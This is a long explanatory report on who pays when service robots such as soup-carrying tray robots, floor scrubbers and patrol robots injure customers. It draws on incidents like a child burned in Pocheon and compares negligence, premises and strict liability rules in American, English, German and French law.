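# Who pays when a service robot injures a customer in a store or restaurant

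## How service robots injure customers, and who stands behind the machine

A service robot is a machine that uses its own sensors and software to move or act while serving customers or tending premises open to them. Such machines carry food in restaurants, scrub supermarket floors, patrol malls and greet shoppers. Some have knocked people down or scalded them. An injured customer must then work out whom to claim against, usually the store (the shop, restaurant or mall that uses the robot around customers) or the maker (the company that makes the robot or sells it under its own name). Software suppliers, rental firms and insurers may also share the cost. The rules for dividing it come mostly from general accident law, which courts and legislatures developed for hazards such as wet floors and faulty appliances.

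*삼성전자는 커피, 현대차는 순찰…사옥에 출근한 로봇들* (박, 2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, for about 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before. That total includes warehouse robots that shoppers never meet. In a Korean national survey for 2023, cited by the Korea Labor Institute researcher 조 (2026) in *외식업의 서비스 로봇 도입과 일터의 변화*, only 0.2 percent of restaurants had a robot. Yet *식당마다 '척척' 음식 나르는 로봇…손님 1000명에게 물었더니 '반전'* (정, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 diners in which 80.4 percent had used one. The two surveys are some years apart and the later one covered dining robots in general, but a fairly small number of busy restaurants can evidently expose many people to robots.

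### The machines and how they stop

The most common type in restaurants is the tray carrier, essentially a set of shelves on wheels. The third-generation ServeBot from the Korean electronics company LG has six wheels with independent suspension, carries up to 40 kilograms and drives off by itself once the customer has taken the food (LG, 2023). Staff can adjust the height of its trays or remove some. Floor scrubbers are self-driving cleaning machines, and shelf scanners travel the aisles checking stock and prices. Patrol robots are heavier. The K5, which the Californian company Knightscope builds for malls and car parks, is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds. Humanoid greeters are the newest type and serve largely as entertainment. One at the Tesla Diner in Hollywood serves popcorn and poses for selfies, according to Illumin.

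Most of the wheeled machines navigate in a similar way. A lidar, a sensor that times the return of laser pulses, measures the distance to walls and furniture all around the robot. From these distances the software draws a floor plan while estimating the robot's position on it, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). 홍, 송 and colleagues, in *비대면 시스템 구현을 위한 자율주행 서빙 로봇*, chose SLAM so that their serving robot could adapt to restaurants with different layouts. Staff mark the tables on the finished map, and the software plans a route to each. The robot keeps scanning as it drives, and when something that isn't on the map stands in its route, it slows, steers around it or stops. Simpler designs only stop, like the one in 박, 오 and colleagues (2023), *스마트 서빙 로봇의 구현*, which halts when an ultrasonic sensor detects something. A basic lidar scans a single horizontal plane and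 can miss an arm or a tabletop above it, which is one reason to add a 3D camera, as LG does.

A robot that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a* covers a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. For example, a robot moving at one metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of one metre per second squared, needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. It will hit a child who steps out half a metre ahead, however good its sensors are. Braking can also spill soup. At that braking rate, broth in a bowl 20 centimetres wide rises about a centimetre up the leading side, and sloshing adds to this. Braking half as hard halves the rise but lengthens the stop to 1.2 metres. Going slower is the better remedy, since at half a metre per second the robot stops within about 23 centimetres under the original braking. LG advertises its suspension as a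 way to minimise spills from sudden stops, so makers know of the problem.

Manufacturers also leave part of the responsibility for safety to the store. In Bear Robotics' *Safety Precautions* for its Servi Plus tray robot, the company tells users to clear chairs and bins from the route, leave the preset speed alone and never mute the robot completely, because people who cannot hear it may walk into it. The company also warns that strong lighting and direct reflections can interfere with the robot's perception. It tells staff to take care with hot dishes on the tray. At peak times, when waiters have the least attention to spare, they are also expected to watch the robot and stop it by hand if a collision seems likely.

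### The Korean burn case

On the afternoon of 14 November 2026, a tray robot was carrying galbitang, a hot beef short-rib soup, through a restaurant in Pocheon, in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province. A young boy walking in the aisle looked back for a moment, he and the robot collided, and the soup spilled onto his arm. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that he had second-degree burns, was treated twice within a week and received medical advice to have the burn checked at hospital visits over the next year. Case Chief, a programme on the Korean television channel JTBC, broadcast the restaurant's CCTV footage twelve days after the accident.

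The reports differ slightly about the collision, and the difference could matter. According to The Korea Daily, the boy turned his head and kept walking without looking forward. In *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상…“형사 고소 진행중”*, Herald Business reporter 민 (2026) describes a robot that drew steadily closer while the boy was looking back, and a collision just as he turned round again to go. If he walked into the robot without looking, it may have had very little time to react. If it kept approaching a child who was facing away, it is harder to explain why it did not stop well short of him. Neither report says whether the robot was braking or names its maker.

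The boy's parent, whom the press calls Mr. A, says the boy was not running or playing and blames the way the robot carried the soup. Mr. A argues that covers or guards could have held the liquid in, that staff could have put the hot dishes on a lower tray, and that the same accident could have happened to an adult. The parent is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurance company and separately pursuing a criminal complaint, which is aimed at punishment by the state. Some online commenters faulted the parent for not watching the child. Others answered that a family restaurant must expect children in its aisles and equip its robots accordingly.

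In February 2026, nine months before the accident, 조 described an owner who ran robots in a pizza and pasta restaurant but would not use them in another that sold galbitang, a soup served boiling. The owner reasoned that one accident there could cost more in compensation than the robots saved in wages, and that a cart pushed by staff was safer. This is one owner's opinion from an interview study, but it suggests that carrying boiling soup on open trays was a recognised hazard. That matters a good deal to a negligence claim, which depends partly on what a careful restaurateur could foresee.

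Korean law governs the dispute, and that law is changing. A day after the broadcast, 이 (2026), in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*, reported that the National Assembly was speeding up work on robot bills, but that the ministries concerned still took different approaches and responsibility for accidents was among the issues left to settle. An American or European analysis can use only the facts of the case.

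### Other incidents and their causes

When a robot hits someone, a sensing failure is the obvious explanation to suspect, but it is hard to confirm. On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. Farber (2016) reports in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* that his mother told the local station ABC7 the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward". It ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. His mother also said a security guard had told her the robot had hurt another child days earlier.

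Knightscope gave a different account, which Crowe (2016) reprints in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. The company said that the boy left his guardians and ran towards the machine, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front quarter, it stopped, and he fell. It added that the sensors had registered no vibration alert and the motors had not shown the fault that an obstacle would cause. This evidence is weak because the robot's log would look the same whether the robot never touched the boy with any force or rolled over a small foot without detecting it. The company held the data, so the family could rely only on what they saw. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classes the case in *Incident 51* as a robustness problem, meaning unsafe operation when the surroundings or inputs change, but the entry rests on press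 items and Knightscope's own statement.

Footage that spread in March 2026 shows a humanoid robot in an apron dancing beside a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocking plates and chopsticks about while staff try to restrain it. The robot probably sensed nothing relevant. Haidilao denied any malfunction. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026), the chain said that the movements were preprogrammed and that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026), from The Mercury News, reports an employee's explanation that someone had started a more vigorous dance mode by accident. Both explanations may be true. The three employees on the scene apparently did not know how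 to use the kill switch, or did not know that there was one.

Haidilao's denial that its robot malfunctioned protects the chain's reputation but somewhat weakens its legal position. If the robot performed exactly as programmed in a spot too narrow for it, a customer has a complaint against the restaurant. The maker may also be liable, because a machine meant to dance among diners arguably should stop when its arm strikes something. Nobody reported an injury, though the boiling broth on hot pot tables could burn someone.

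The incident in Saratov, Russia, deserves more scepticism. In footage that surfaced on 1 September 2026, a customer in an electronics store offers a humanoid robot his hand, gets no response and pushes it, and the robot lashes out with martial-arts moves. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) describes punches and kicks that two employees could barely stop. The Beijing News (新京报) article *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) says the customer dodged in time and was unhurt. The store itself published the video, which added to the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt, and *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) notes that viewers wondered whether someone was controlling the robot remotely. Monitor also mentions a less doubtful case at a botanical garden in Urumqi, China, where a robot in a martial-arts show accidentally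 kicked a child standing nearby.

Each explanation in these disputes points to a different payer.

| Cause | Where someone alleges it | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the robot detects a person too late or not at all | Stanford, in the mother's account | The maker, or a store that neglected the sensors |
| Store set-up: tight space, open trays, hot dishes placed high | Pocheon, in the parent's account; Cupertino, in Haidilao's | The store, and the maker if the design invited it |
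| Staff command: an employee starts the wrong routine or cannot stop it | Cupertino, in an employee's account | The store, as employer |
| Customer conduct: someone runs into the robot, pushes it or fails to watch a child | Stanford, in Knightscope's account; Saratov; Pocheon, among online commenters | The customer, who may recover less or nothing |

Most accidents will have more than one of these causes. The boy in Pocheon looked away, the soup was uncovered, and the robot did not stop in time.

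Nobody appears to have counted how often such accidents happen. The AI Incident Database lists individual cases, and the 27 reports under its Stanford entry all concern one collision, so they reflect press interest rather than the number of accidents. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* groups the Cupertino incident with one at a Houston restaurant, and a language model wrote its summary from news articles. 조 found, without giving a figure, that collisions and trapping accidents happen occasionally in restaurants, and that the collision itself seldom does serious harm, while falling dishes and toppling robots can. The federation's statistics cover shipments, not accidents. Lawsuits are another possible source, and the press did report a parking attendant's suit in Arizona against the delivery-robot company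 Starship, but claims that insurers settle privately leave no public record.

Knightscope gave one of the few available figures for robot use when it stated that its K5s had covered over 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident before the one at Stanford. One injury in 35,000 hours, or two if the guard's remark was accurate, is not enough to estimate a reliable rate. A rate for a patrol robot that moves at walking pace or slower would also be of little use in estimating how often restaurant robots spill soup on customers.

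### The companies behind one machine

Several companies may contribute to a single service robot. Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouse stores, runs almost 600 self-driving floor scrubbers. Tennant, an American manufacturer of cleaning equipment, builds them, and Brain Corp, a San Diego software company, supplies the operating system that steers them. In 2022 the chain finished adding scanning towers to the scrubbers, according to Walmart's *Sam’s Club Finalizes National Deployment of ‘Inventory Scan’* (2022). The towers record stock levels, prices and product positions as the scrubbers clean. They also run on Brain Corp's software and are connected to the cloud.

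Suppose one of these scrubbers hits a shopper's ankle. If the brakes were worn, the fault may lie with Tennant or whoever services the machine. If the software misread a person crouching at a low shelf, the fault lies with Brain Corp. If an employee sent the scrubber out on a crowded Saturday, the fault lies with the retailer. The shopper has probably never heard of Brain Corp, has no contract with it or Tennant, and cannot tell from the outside what went wrong. The companies usually have contracts with one another that reallocate the cost after the customer has been paid.

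Restaurants often do not own their robots. Aju News put the number of serving robots in South Korea at about 8,000 in 2023, over 3,000 of them under a single operator, VD Company, and described rental subscriptions that include maintenance and software updates. Such a rental firm can change how a robot drives after the restaurant has accepted it. Telecom operators have also entered the business. LG's *‘U+로봇’ 고도화… 원격으로 문제점 미리 파악해 사용성 ↑* (2023) describes an LG Uplus platform that collects operating data from different manufacturers' robots in real time and allows remote control, so that a dealer can spot a fault before the restaurant owner does. Whoever runs such a platform may hold the best evidence of what went wrong, and may also have to explain why nobody acted on a warning.

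### Fault, strict liability and the other basic terms

An injured customer can rely on two broad types of liability. Fault liability, which common-law lawyers call negligence, requires showing that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. On the Pocheon facts, the customer could argue that a reasonable restaurateur does not send open bowls of near-boiling soup down an aisle where children walk. The restaurant could answer that it followed the maker's instructions exactly, and if the court found its care reasonable, the claim would fail, however bad the burn.

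Strict liability, best known for its use against makers of products, does not depend on carelessness, so a maker that tested its robot conscientiously may still have to pay. The customer normally has to show that the robot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the law entitles people to expect of a product. Legal systems test for defects in different ways, and under some tests the question is close to whether the maker designed the product carelessly.

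Whichever legal route the customer takes, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it normally lies with the claimant. American civil courts require the claimant to show that their version is more likely true than not, while German judges must in principle be convinced of it. The burden often decides robot accident cases, because CCTV may show the collision but not what the robot's lidar measured half a second earlier. Legislatures and courts sometimes help the claimant with a presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it.

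If the customer was also careless, a court applying comparative fault assigns them a percentage of the blame and reduces the award by that much. Most American states refuse any award once the customer's share reaches half, or in some states exceeds it. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply the old rule that almost any contributing carelessness defeats a negligence claim. Many American states treat a child below a certain age as incapable of negligence, and German law does the same for children under seven. Most American courts also don't hold a parent's poor supervision against the child's own claim, so the online argument about who should have been watching the boy in Pocheon would carry less legal weight in those courts than commenters may think.

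When more than one party is responsible for an injury, joint liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any of them. The one who pays then has recourse, a right to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court values an adult customer's burns at $100,000 and finds the restaurant 50 percent at fault, the maker 30 percent and the customer 20 percent. The award is $80,000. Under joint liability, the customer can collect all of it from the restaurant, which must then seek $30,000 from the maker. Many American states have limited joint liability so that each defendant owes only its own share, and there the customer must collect $50,000 from the restaurant and $30,000 from the maker. If the maker is bankrupt, the missing $30,000 is the restaurant's loss under joint liability and the customer's loss under separate shares.

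## Claims against the store: negligence and the duty to keep premises safe

An injured customer usually claims against the store first, because the customer knows its name, it probably has liability insurance, and its staff decided where the robot would drive. No American state appears to have a special rule for robots that hurt people indoors, so the customer brings an ordinary negligence claim. This requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury that the breach caused, and losses such as medical bills or lasting scars.

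Lawyers rarely dispute that a store owes its customers a duty of care. A customer is an invitee, someone who enters at the occupier's invitation for a purpose connected with its business, and so is a child who comes along for the meal. Under premises liability, the branch of negligence law that applies to whoever controls a place, the store must take reasonable care to protect invitees from dangers it knows about or would discover by being careful. California and some other states have dropped the old categories of visitor and require reasonable care towards everyone, which changes little for a shopper. Drawing on earlier Texas cases, the Fifth Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, wrote that the duty "does not make the possessor an insurer of the invitee's safety". An injury alone therefore does not entitle a customer to money, unless a court is willing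 to infer carelessness from the accident.

### Is a moving robot a condition or an activity?

Texas courts divide these claims into two kinds. A premises defect claim concerns a dangerous state of the property, such as a slippery floor, that the owner failed to fix or warn about. A negligent activity claim concerns harmful conduct under way when the injury happens (Texas Real Estate Research Center, 2024). In a premises defect claim, the customer must prove notice, meaning that the store knew of the danger or would have known if it had been reasonably careful. A negligent activity claim has no separate notice requirement, and the jury decides whether the store acted carelessly.

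Many supermarket cases depend on whether the store had notice of the hazard. In *Mouton v. Wal-Mart Stores Texas, L.L.C.* (5th Cir. April 2025), a shopper who slipped on a translucent substance in Houston lost without a trial because she had no evidence that the store knew about it.

The leading case on the line between negligent activity claims and premises claims is the Supreme Court of Texas' *Keetch v. Kroger Co.* (1992). Linda Keetch slipped in the floral department of a Kroger supermarket, where an employee had been spraying plants with leaf polish. The employee finished before 7 p.m., and Keetch fell at about 7:30. The jury found that the slippery spot posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not find that Kroger knew or should have known of it, so she received nothing. On appeal, she argued that spraying plants where customers walk was a negligent activity, a claim that would not have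 required her to prove such knowledge. The court rejected this argument because an activity claim requires an injury from the activity itself or as its "contemporaneous result", and the spraying had ended before she fell. It added that almost any man-made hazard can be traced to some activity, so a looser test would have erased the distinction between the two claims. The Fifth Circuit (2023) briefly rejected an activity claim against Kroger on the same ground.

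A tray robot rolling down an aisle seems to count as an activity, because the injury happens while the robot is moving, perhaps half a minute after staff loaded it and sent it off. The closest comparison is an employee pushing shopping carts. Exlitem's *Grocery Store Customer Wins $292K After Shopping Cart Injury* (2026) reports that a Florida jury awarded about $292,000 to a woman after a supermarket employee pushed carts into her. It would be odd if a store were in a better legal position because a robot hit the customer instead.

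A store could reply that no employee was doing anything at the moment of the collision, and that the robot was equipment, like the automatic doors and escalators that courts often regard as part of the premises. That argument is stronger when someone trips over a robot parked across a doorway. No American court seems to have ruled on the question, and a careful lawyer would plead both negligence and premises liability. After a motorized cart jerked forward outside a New York supermarket, Alfred Kenlaw similarly alleged carelessness with both the premises and the cart, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Disabled Customer Injured When Motorized Shopping Cart Jerked Forward*.

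The label also matters less for a robot than for a puddle, because a store can hardly claim not to know that it runs a robot, though it can still deny knowing that the robot was dangerous. The Keetch court relied on *Seideneck v. Cal Bayreuther Associates* (1970), in which a visitor to a Dallas showroom tripped on a throw rug. The showroom had put the rug there, but the visitor lost because nothing proved that the showroom knew the rug was an unreasonable risk. A restaurant whose robot had made thousands of trips without an accident would make a similar argument.

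### Hazards the store created, and self-service shops

In most states a customer does not have to prove notice of a hazard that the store or its employees created. Texas is stricter. Its Supreme Court held in Keetch that a jury may infer that a store knew of a hazard it created, but does not have to. Justice Hecht, concurring, explained that an employee can accidentally spray something on a floor without knowing it. Justice Mauzy, dissenting, called the result an "ignorance defense" and pointed out that the store, unlike the customer, controls its staff and can adopt safeguards. Self-driving machines strengthen Mauzy's objection, because an employee who spills something usually notices, whereas a scrubber may leak at a threshold without anyone knowing. If liability depends on what people knew, a store gains a legal advantage by replacing employees with machines.

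The mode-of-operation rule also relaxes the notice requirement. When a store chooses to operate in a way that regularly creates hazards, such as letting shoppers serve themselves from open bins, an injured customer need not prove that staff knew about the particular item on the floor. New Jersey courts apply the rule under that name, and Texas reached a similar result in 1983. According to LexPlug's case summary of *Corbin v. Safeway Stores, Inc.*, Gary Corbin slipped on a grape in front of a self-service bin and saw no mat on the tiles. Safeway admitted knowing that its grape display carried an unusually high risk, so Corbin did not have to prove that it knew about that grape.

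Courts have limited the idea. In *H.E. Butt Grocery Co. v. Resendez* (1999), according to LexPlug, the Texas court required evidence that the particular manner of display was dangerous. The store had set its bowl of sample grapes below the table top, fitted a railing and laid mats on a non-skid floor. The Texas Civil Justice League, an advocacy group, reads *Corbin* narrowly, saying Safeway lost because its use of non-slip mats proved that it had foreseen the danger. In *Prioleau v. Kentucky Fried Chicken* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court limited the rule to self-service operations and declined to apply it to a woman who had slipped on her way to the restroom.

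Diners often lift their own bowls off a robot's tray, so a spill at the table might count as a self-service hazard under New Jersey's mode-of-operation rule. A New Jersey court probably wouldn't apply the rule to a collision in the aisle, which has little to do with customers handling goods.

### The soup robot and the wet floor

If the Korean burn case had happened in Texas and the court classed the moving robot as an activity, the boy's lawyer would only have to persuade the jury that the restaurant had been careless. If the court classed it as a condition, the lawyer would also have to prove that the restaurant knew, or should have known, of the danger. That looks achievable, because staff knew that the soup was scalding and the bowls were open, and they could see children in the room. The hazard is also familiar in the trade. OrionStar's *Navigating Tight Aisles and Hot Liquids* (2026),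 a robot maker's marketing page, describes cafés as places of tight pathways and constant hot-drink traffic. Under Corbin, the lawyer would not have to prove that the restaurant knew this child was about to turn round.

A claim involving the scrubber is harder for the customer because, once the machine has moved on, the wet patch it left is a condition, like the Green Glo in *Keetch*. The closest precedent is the Fifth Circuit's *Garcia v. Wal-Mart Stores Tex., L.L.C.* (2018), which involved a scrubber driven by an employee. At 5:56 a.m. the machine paused where brown tile met white vinyl flooring. The employee left without checking for wet spots, mopping or putting out signs, although Wal-Mart's policies called for signs and for mopping up whatever the scrubber left in low spots. Thirteen people crossed the area without slipping before Leoncio Garcia slipped at 6:21 on what he described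 as the exact spot.

The trial judge ruled for Wal-Mart because the liquid could just as easily have come from rubbish bins that McDonald's employees had dragged past. Wal-Mart also argued that, under Keetch, evidence that it had made the spill carried no weight once it denied knowing about it. The appeals court rejected both arguments and sent the case back. Justia's *Garcia v. Wal-Mart Stores Texas, LLC* (2018) notes that the liquid formed a concentrated puddle rather than the trail a leaking bin would leave.

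If the scrubber had been self-driving, Garcia would have had better evidence of where the water came from, assuming he could get the machine's log. The log might show when the scrubber passed and whether it paused, while the store's video was too coarse to show any liquid. He would have had weaker evidence of what the store knew, because no operator would have been there to see the puddle. His best argument would be that a store whose written policy says scrubbers leave water in low spots should send someone to check for it. In a state that requires no notice of hazards the store created, he would only have to prove that the scrubber made the puddle and that the store had been careless about it. If the scrubber had hit his ankle instead, he would have had an activity claim.

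### What reasonable care could require

Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose lidded bowls cost a restaurant $400 a year, and without them there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $300,000 burn. The expected loss is $600, so the restaurant should buy the bowls. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $300, and the formula would not require them. Since nobody has counted robot accidents, a jury would have to judge the probability by common sense.

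Lids and lower trays, which the boy's parent asked for, are the obvious precautions against soup spills. Better collision avoidance does not replace them, because hard braking can spill an open bowl. Staff can also often choose a route that avoids the toilets or a play area, or deliver hot dishes by hand where no such route exists.

Bear Robotics tells users not to change the preset speed of its Servi Plus, so a restaurant that finds the robot too fast for a narrow aisle should either keep it out of that aisle or ask the supplier to slow it down. Bear Robotics' *Emergency Collision Prevention* advertises a feature that tracks moving obstacles and applies the brakes, and a customer's lawyer could ask in court why the store rented a robot without one.

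How closely staff must watch a robot depends on what it does. The most detailed accounts come from China, where humanoid robots performing in malls and parks have hurt several people. In 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an amusement park manager said that the park trains all staff, keeps four regular operators, posts a safety officer at every show, and bans large, fast movements while children interact with the robots. The manager admitted that the industry has no common standard and that such measures depend on self-discipline. The engineer Zhou Di, interviewed in 胡淑娟's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), warned against relying on the robot to detect danger, because children run suddenly and people block its sensors. Zhou recommended solid barriers around any robot that kicks or swings its arms, with an emergency stop button within reach.

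Stores have to put up real barriers. At a mall in Linyi in March 2026, staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but a boy climbed over it and was struck by the leg of a robot performing a martial-arts routine. The rental firm said the robot could not stop a movement once commanded. An American jury might well find that the mall was careful and that the robot was badly designed.

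A warning can be enough to protect a store against an adult's negligence claim. In *Johnson v. The Kroger Company* (FindLaw), the store had placed two yellow cones beside a leaking cooler, and it won the case after a shopper slipped nearby. A robot's beeping or a sign on the door might likewise protect a restaurant against an adult's claim, but neither does much to protect a toddler.

A store should act on a near miss, if only because the incident is evidence that it had notice of the danger. If the Stanford robot had hurt another child days earlier, as a guard allegedly said, the mall would have found it hard to argue that the danger was unknown. Incidents at other locations are weaker evidence. In *Flores v. Wal-Mart*, also on FindLaw, a customer blamed a fallen clothes hanger, and her evidence about hangers in other Wal-Mart stores failed to prove that the company knew of a persistent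 problem. A chain whose robots all run the same software may find it harder to dismiss incidents at its other stores, since a flaw in one robot is probably present in all of them.

A store that rents a robot still has these duties. When a bakery supplier's cart hit a shopper at an Acme supermarket in Delaware, Judge Jurden ruled that a jury must decide whether Acme had been a reasonably prudent shopkeeper, even though Acme had not overseen the supplier's work (Insurance Journal, 2021).

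Many stores will answer that they followed the maker's instructions. That is good evidence of care, and it may be decisive on technical matters such as sensor calibration, where a restaurateur has no better source of advice. But it is not conclusive, and courts treat industry custom the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios were held unseaworthy although most of the trade had none. A manual written for every restaurant cannot describe each one's aisles, and Bear's manual expressly leaves hot dishes to the staff's care. The instructions are more dangerous to a store that ignored them, because a customer can easily explain to a jury why muting the robot or cluttering its route with chairs was a breach.

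### Causation and the customer's share

The customer must also prove that the store's particular carelessness caused the injury. Barbara Rieger was shopping at a Giant Eagle store near Cleveland in 2012 when another customer lost control of a motorized cart. It threw her four feet, and she hit her head on a shelf. She complained that the store had never shown customers how to drive the carts, and a jury awarded her $1.2 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Woman Hit by Electric Grocery Cart Awarded $1.2 Million* (2016). By the end, $360,000 was at stake, according to Above the Law (2019). The Supreme Court of Ohio then threw out the award because she had not shown that instruction would have prevented the collision.

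The same problem could arise with a robot's speed. As worked out earlier, a tray robot needs 70 centimetres to stop from one metre per second and 23 centimetres from half that speed. If a child turns into its path 50 centimetres ahead, the robot hits the child only at the higher speed, so a careless speed setting has caused the burn. If the child turns 10 centimetres ahead, the robot hits the child at either speed, and the family must base its claim on the missing lid. The Pocheon reports do not give this distance.

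Customers must also look out for their own safety. In *Armendariz v. Wal-Mart*, another case on FindLaw, the store argued that it owed no duty over a misplaced pallet because the pallet was open and obvious, and the customer answered that her cart had hidden it. A robot with lights and music is a very obvious hazard, but courts usually excuse a store on this ground only if the customer could have avoided the hazard, which is harder when it is moving towards them.

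Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, children under five cannot be negligent. Older children need only be as careful as a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A boy of four in the Pocheon case would therefore lose no compensation for looking backwards, while a boy of eight might have to bear a small share of the blame. The allowance for children also affects whether a restaurant has breached its duty, since one that welcomes families has to plan for children who don't look where they are going.

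### The same burn in England, Germany and France

English law has no separate notice test for dangerous conditions. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, the occupier owes every lawful visitor a "common duty of care", which is a duty to take reasonable care to see that the visitor will be reasonably safe in using the premises for the purpose of the visit. The Act covers dangers from the state of the premises and from things done on them. Judges have disagreed about how far it covers activities, but where it doesn't apply, ordinary negligence law imposes much the same standard.

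Under the Act, an occupier must also be prepared for children to be less careful than adults. Restaurants can answer with *Phipps v Rochester Corporation* (1955), in which the judge held that occupiers may expect prudent parents to look after very small children. They could also cite *Bogle v McDonald's* (2002), in which the High Court rejected claims by customers, many of them small children, scalded by spilled tea and coffee, because people want such drinks hot and know the risk. But the Pocheon boy had not bought or handled the soup that burned him. The restaurant's robot was carrying it past him, and an English court would probably find the restaurant liable for leaving it uncovered. Courts in other common-law countries have held café operators liable for injuries from more ordinary objects. In a Sydney case described in Barry Nilsson's *Child awarded damages after unsecured café table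 causes serious injury* (2026), a six-year-old won damages from the local council that ran the café.

An English restaurant might instead blame the firm that maintains its robot. Under the Act's contractor clause, an occupier is not liable for a contractor's faulty construction, maintenance or repair work if the occupier acted reasonably in hiring the contractor and took reasonable steps to check that the firm was competent and had done the work properly. How much checking is reasonable depends on the work. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a building owner who had hired competent lift engineers was not liable when their bad repair let the lift fall. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a school's governors were liable for a step that a cleaner had left icy, since anyone could have seen the ice. A software update resembles the lift repair. Open bowls on a top tray are more like the icy step,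 so the clause would not help in the Pocheon case.

German courts start from the *Verkehrssicherungspflicht*, a duty they developed under section 823 of the Civil Code. Whoever creates or maintains a source of danger must take the precautions that a prudent person would consider necessary and that can reasonably be expected. On the Pocheon facts, a court would probably find a breach, because the danger was serious and the remedy cheap. The family could also claim in contract, because a restaurant has a contractual duty to protect its guests' health. Once a guest proves a breach of that duty, section 280 requires the restaurant to disprove fault. The duty also covers children in the party. In the "vegetable leaf" case of 1976, the Federal Court of Justice let a girl who had slipped in a supermarket rely on the store's duties towards her mother.

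A court that lets a child share in the parent's contractual protection may also reduce the child's damages for the parent's carelessness, which it would not normally do in a tort claim under section 823. If the restaurant could show that the parent had ignored a warning, the family would do better in tort, where a child under seven would recover in full.

Under French law, the boy could claim without proving that the restaurant was at fault. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, and since the *Jand'heur* judgment of 1930 a keeper cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The victim must show that the thing played an active part in the damage, which courts presume when a moving object touched the victim. If the thing was motionless, the victim must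 prove that its position or state was abnormal. A shopper who slips behind a scrubber must therefore prove that the floor was abnormally slippery, while the Pocheon boy could rely on the moving tray and the soup on his arm. The restaurant could avoid liability entirely only by proving force majeure, an outside event that it could neither foresee nor resist, and a child in a restaurant aisle meets neither condition.

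The restaurant might also argue that the meal contract covered the boy. If the court agreed, he would have to prove fault, because French claimants who have a contract with the defendant must normally sue under it, and courts generally require only reasonable care of a restaurateur for a diner's physical safety. His family would answer that he had no contract of his own. The problem does not arise in a shop that anyone may enter. Or the restaurant might argue that it was keeper only of the robot's behaviour, while the maker remained keeper of its structure. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted this split in a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders. This argument would suit a sensor failure better than an open bowl.

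Although liability in France is strict, the Cour de cassation held in 1984 that a young child's careless act can reduce the award, even if the child was too young to understand the danger. A four-year-old who walked into the robot without looking could lose part of a French award, while American and German courts would generally deduct nothing for the child's conduct.

### Judgments on robots that hurt customers

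No American, Korean or European court appears to have published a judgment on a customer injured by a service robot. The one reported judgment, described in People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), comes from Chaozhou in southern China. In March 2024 a food-delivery robot knocked down a child under four who was running in a restaurant, cutting the child's left brow. The restaurant paid some of the medical bills and waived the meal charge, but the two sides could not agree on the rest. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), complaining of missing safety signs and poor protection. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly reminded the mother to watch the child.

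The Xiangqiao District People's Court found that the restaurant had not produced enough evidence that it had met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the guardian at fault for poor supervision, and ordered the restaurant to pay 50 percent of the loss. In effect, the restaurant had to prove that it had been careful, which an American court would not normally require. The family recovered only half its loss because of the guardian's conduct, a reduction that most American courts would refuse. The case gives little guidance on what a careful restaurant should do, because a local court was deciding a small claim and the newspaper report does not describe the robot's speed or route.

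Other disputes have ended privately or are still open. The family of a five-year-old girl who lost four teeth when a robot kicked her at a science museum in Xiangyang settled on undisclosed terms more than nine months later, according to 胡淑娟. The Arizona parking attendant's suit against Starship alleges negligence and strict product liability, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). But she was working on a university campus and is suing the robot company, so the case may have little bearing on stores' liability. American legal writing on restaurants hasn't gone much further than DiPietro's *Are Robots Slowly Replacing Humans as Restaurant Waiters?*, which leaves open whether a restaurant is liable for its robot as it is for a waiter.

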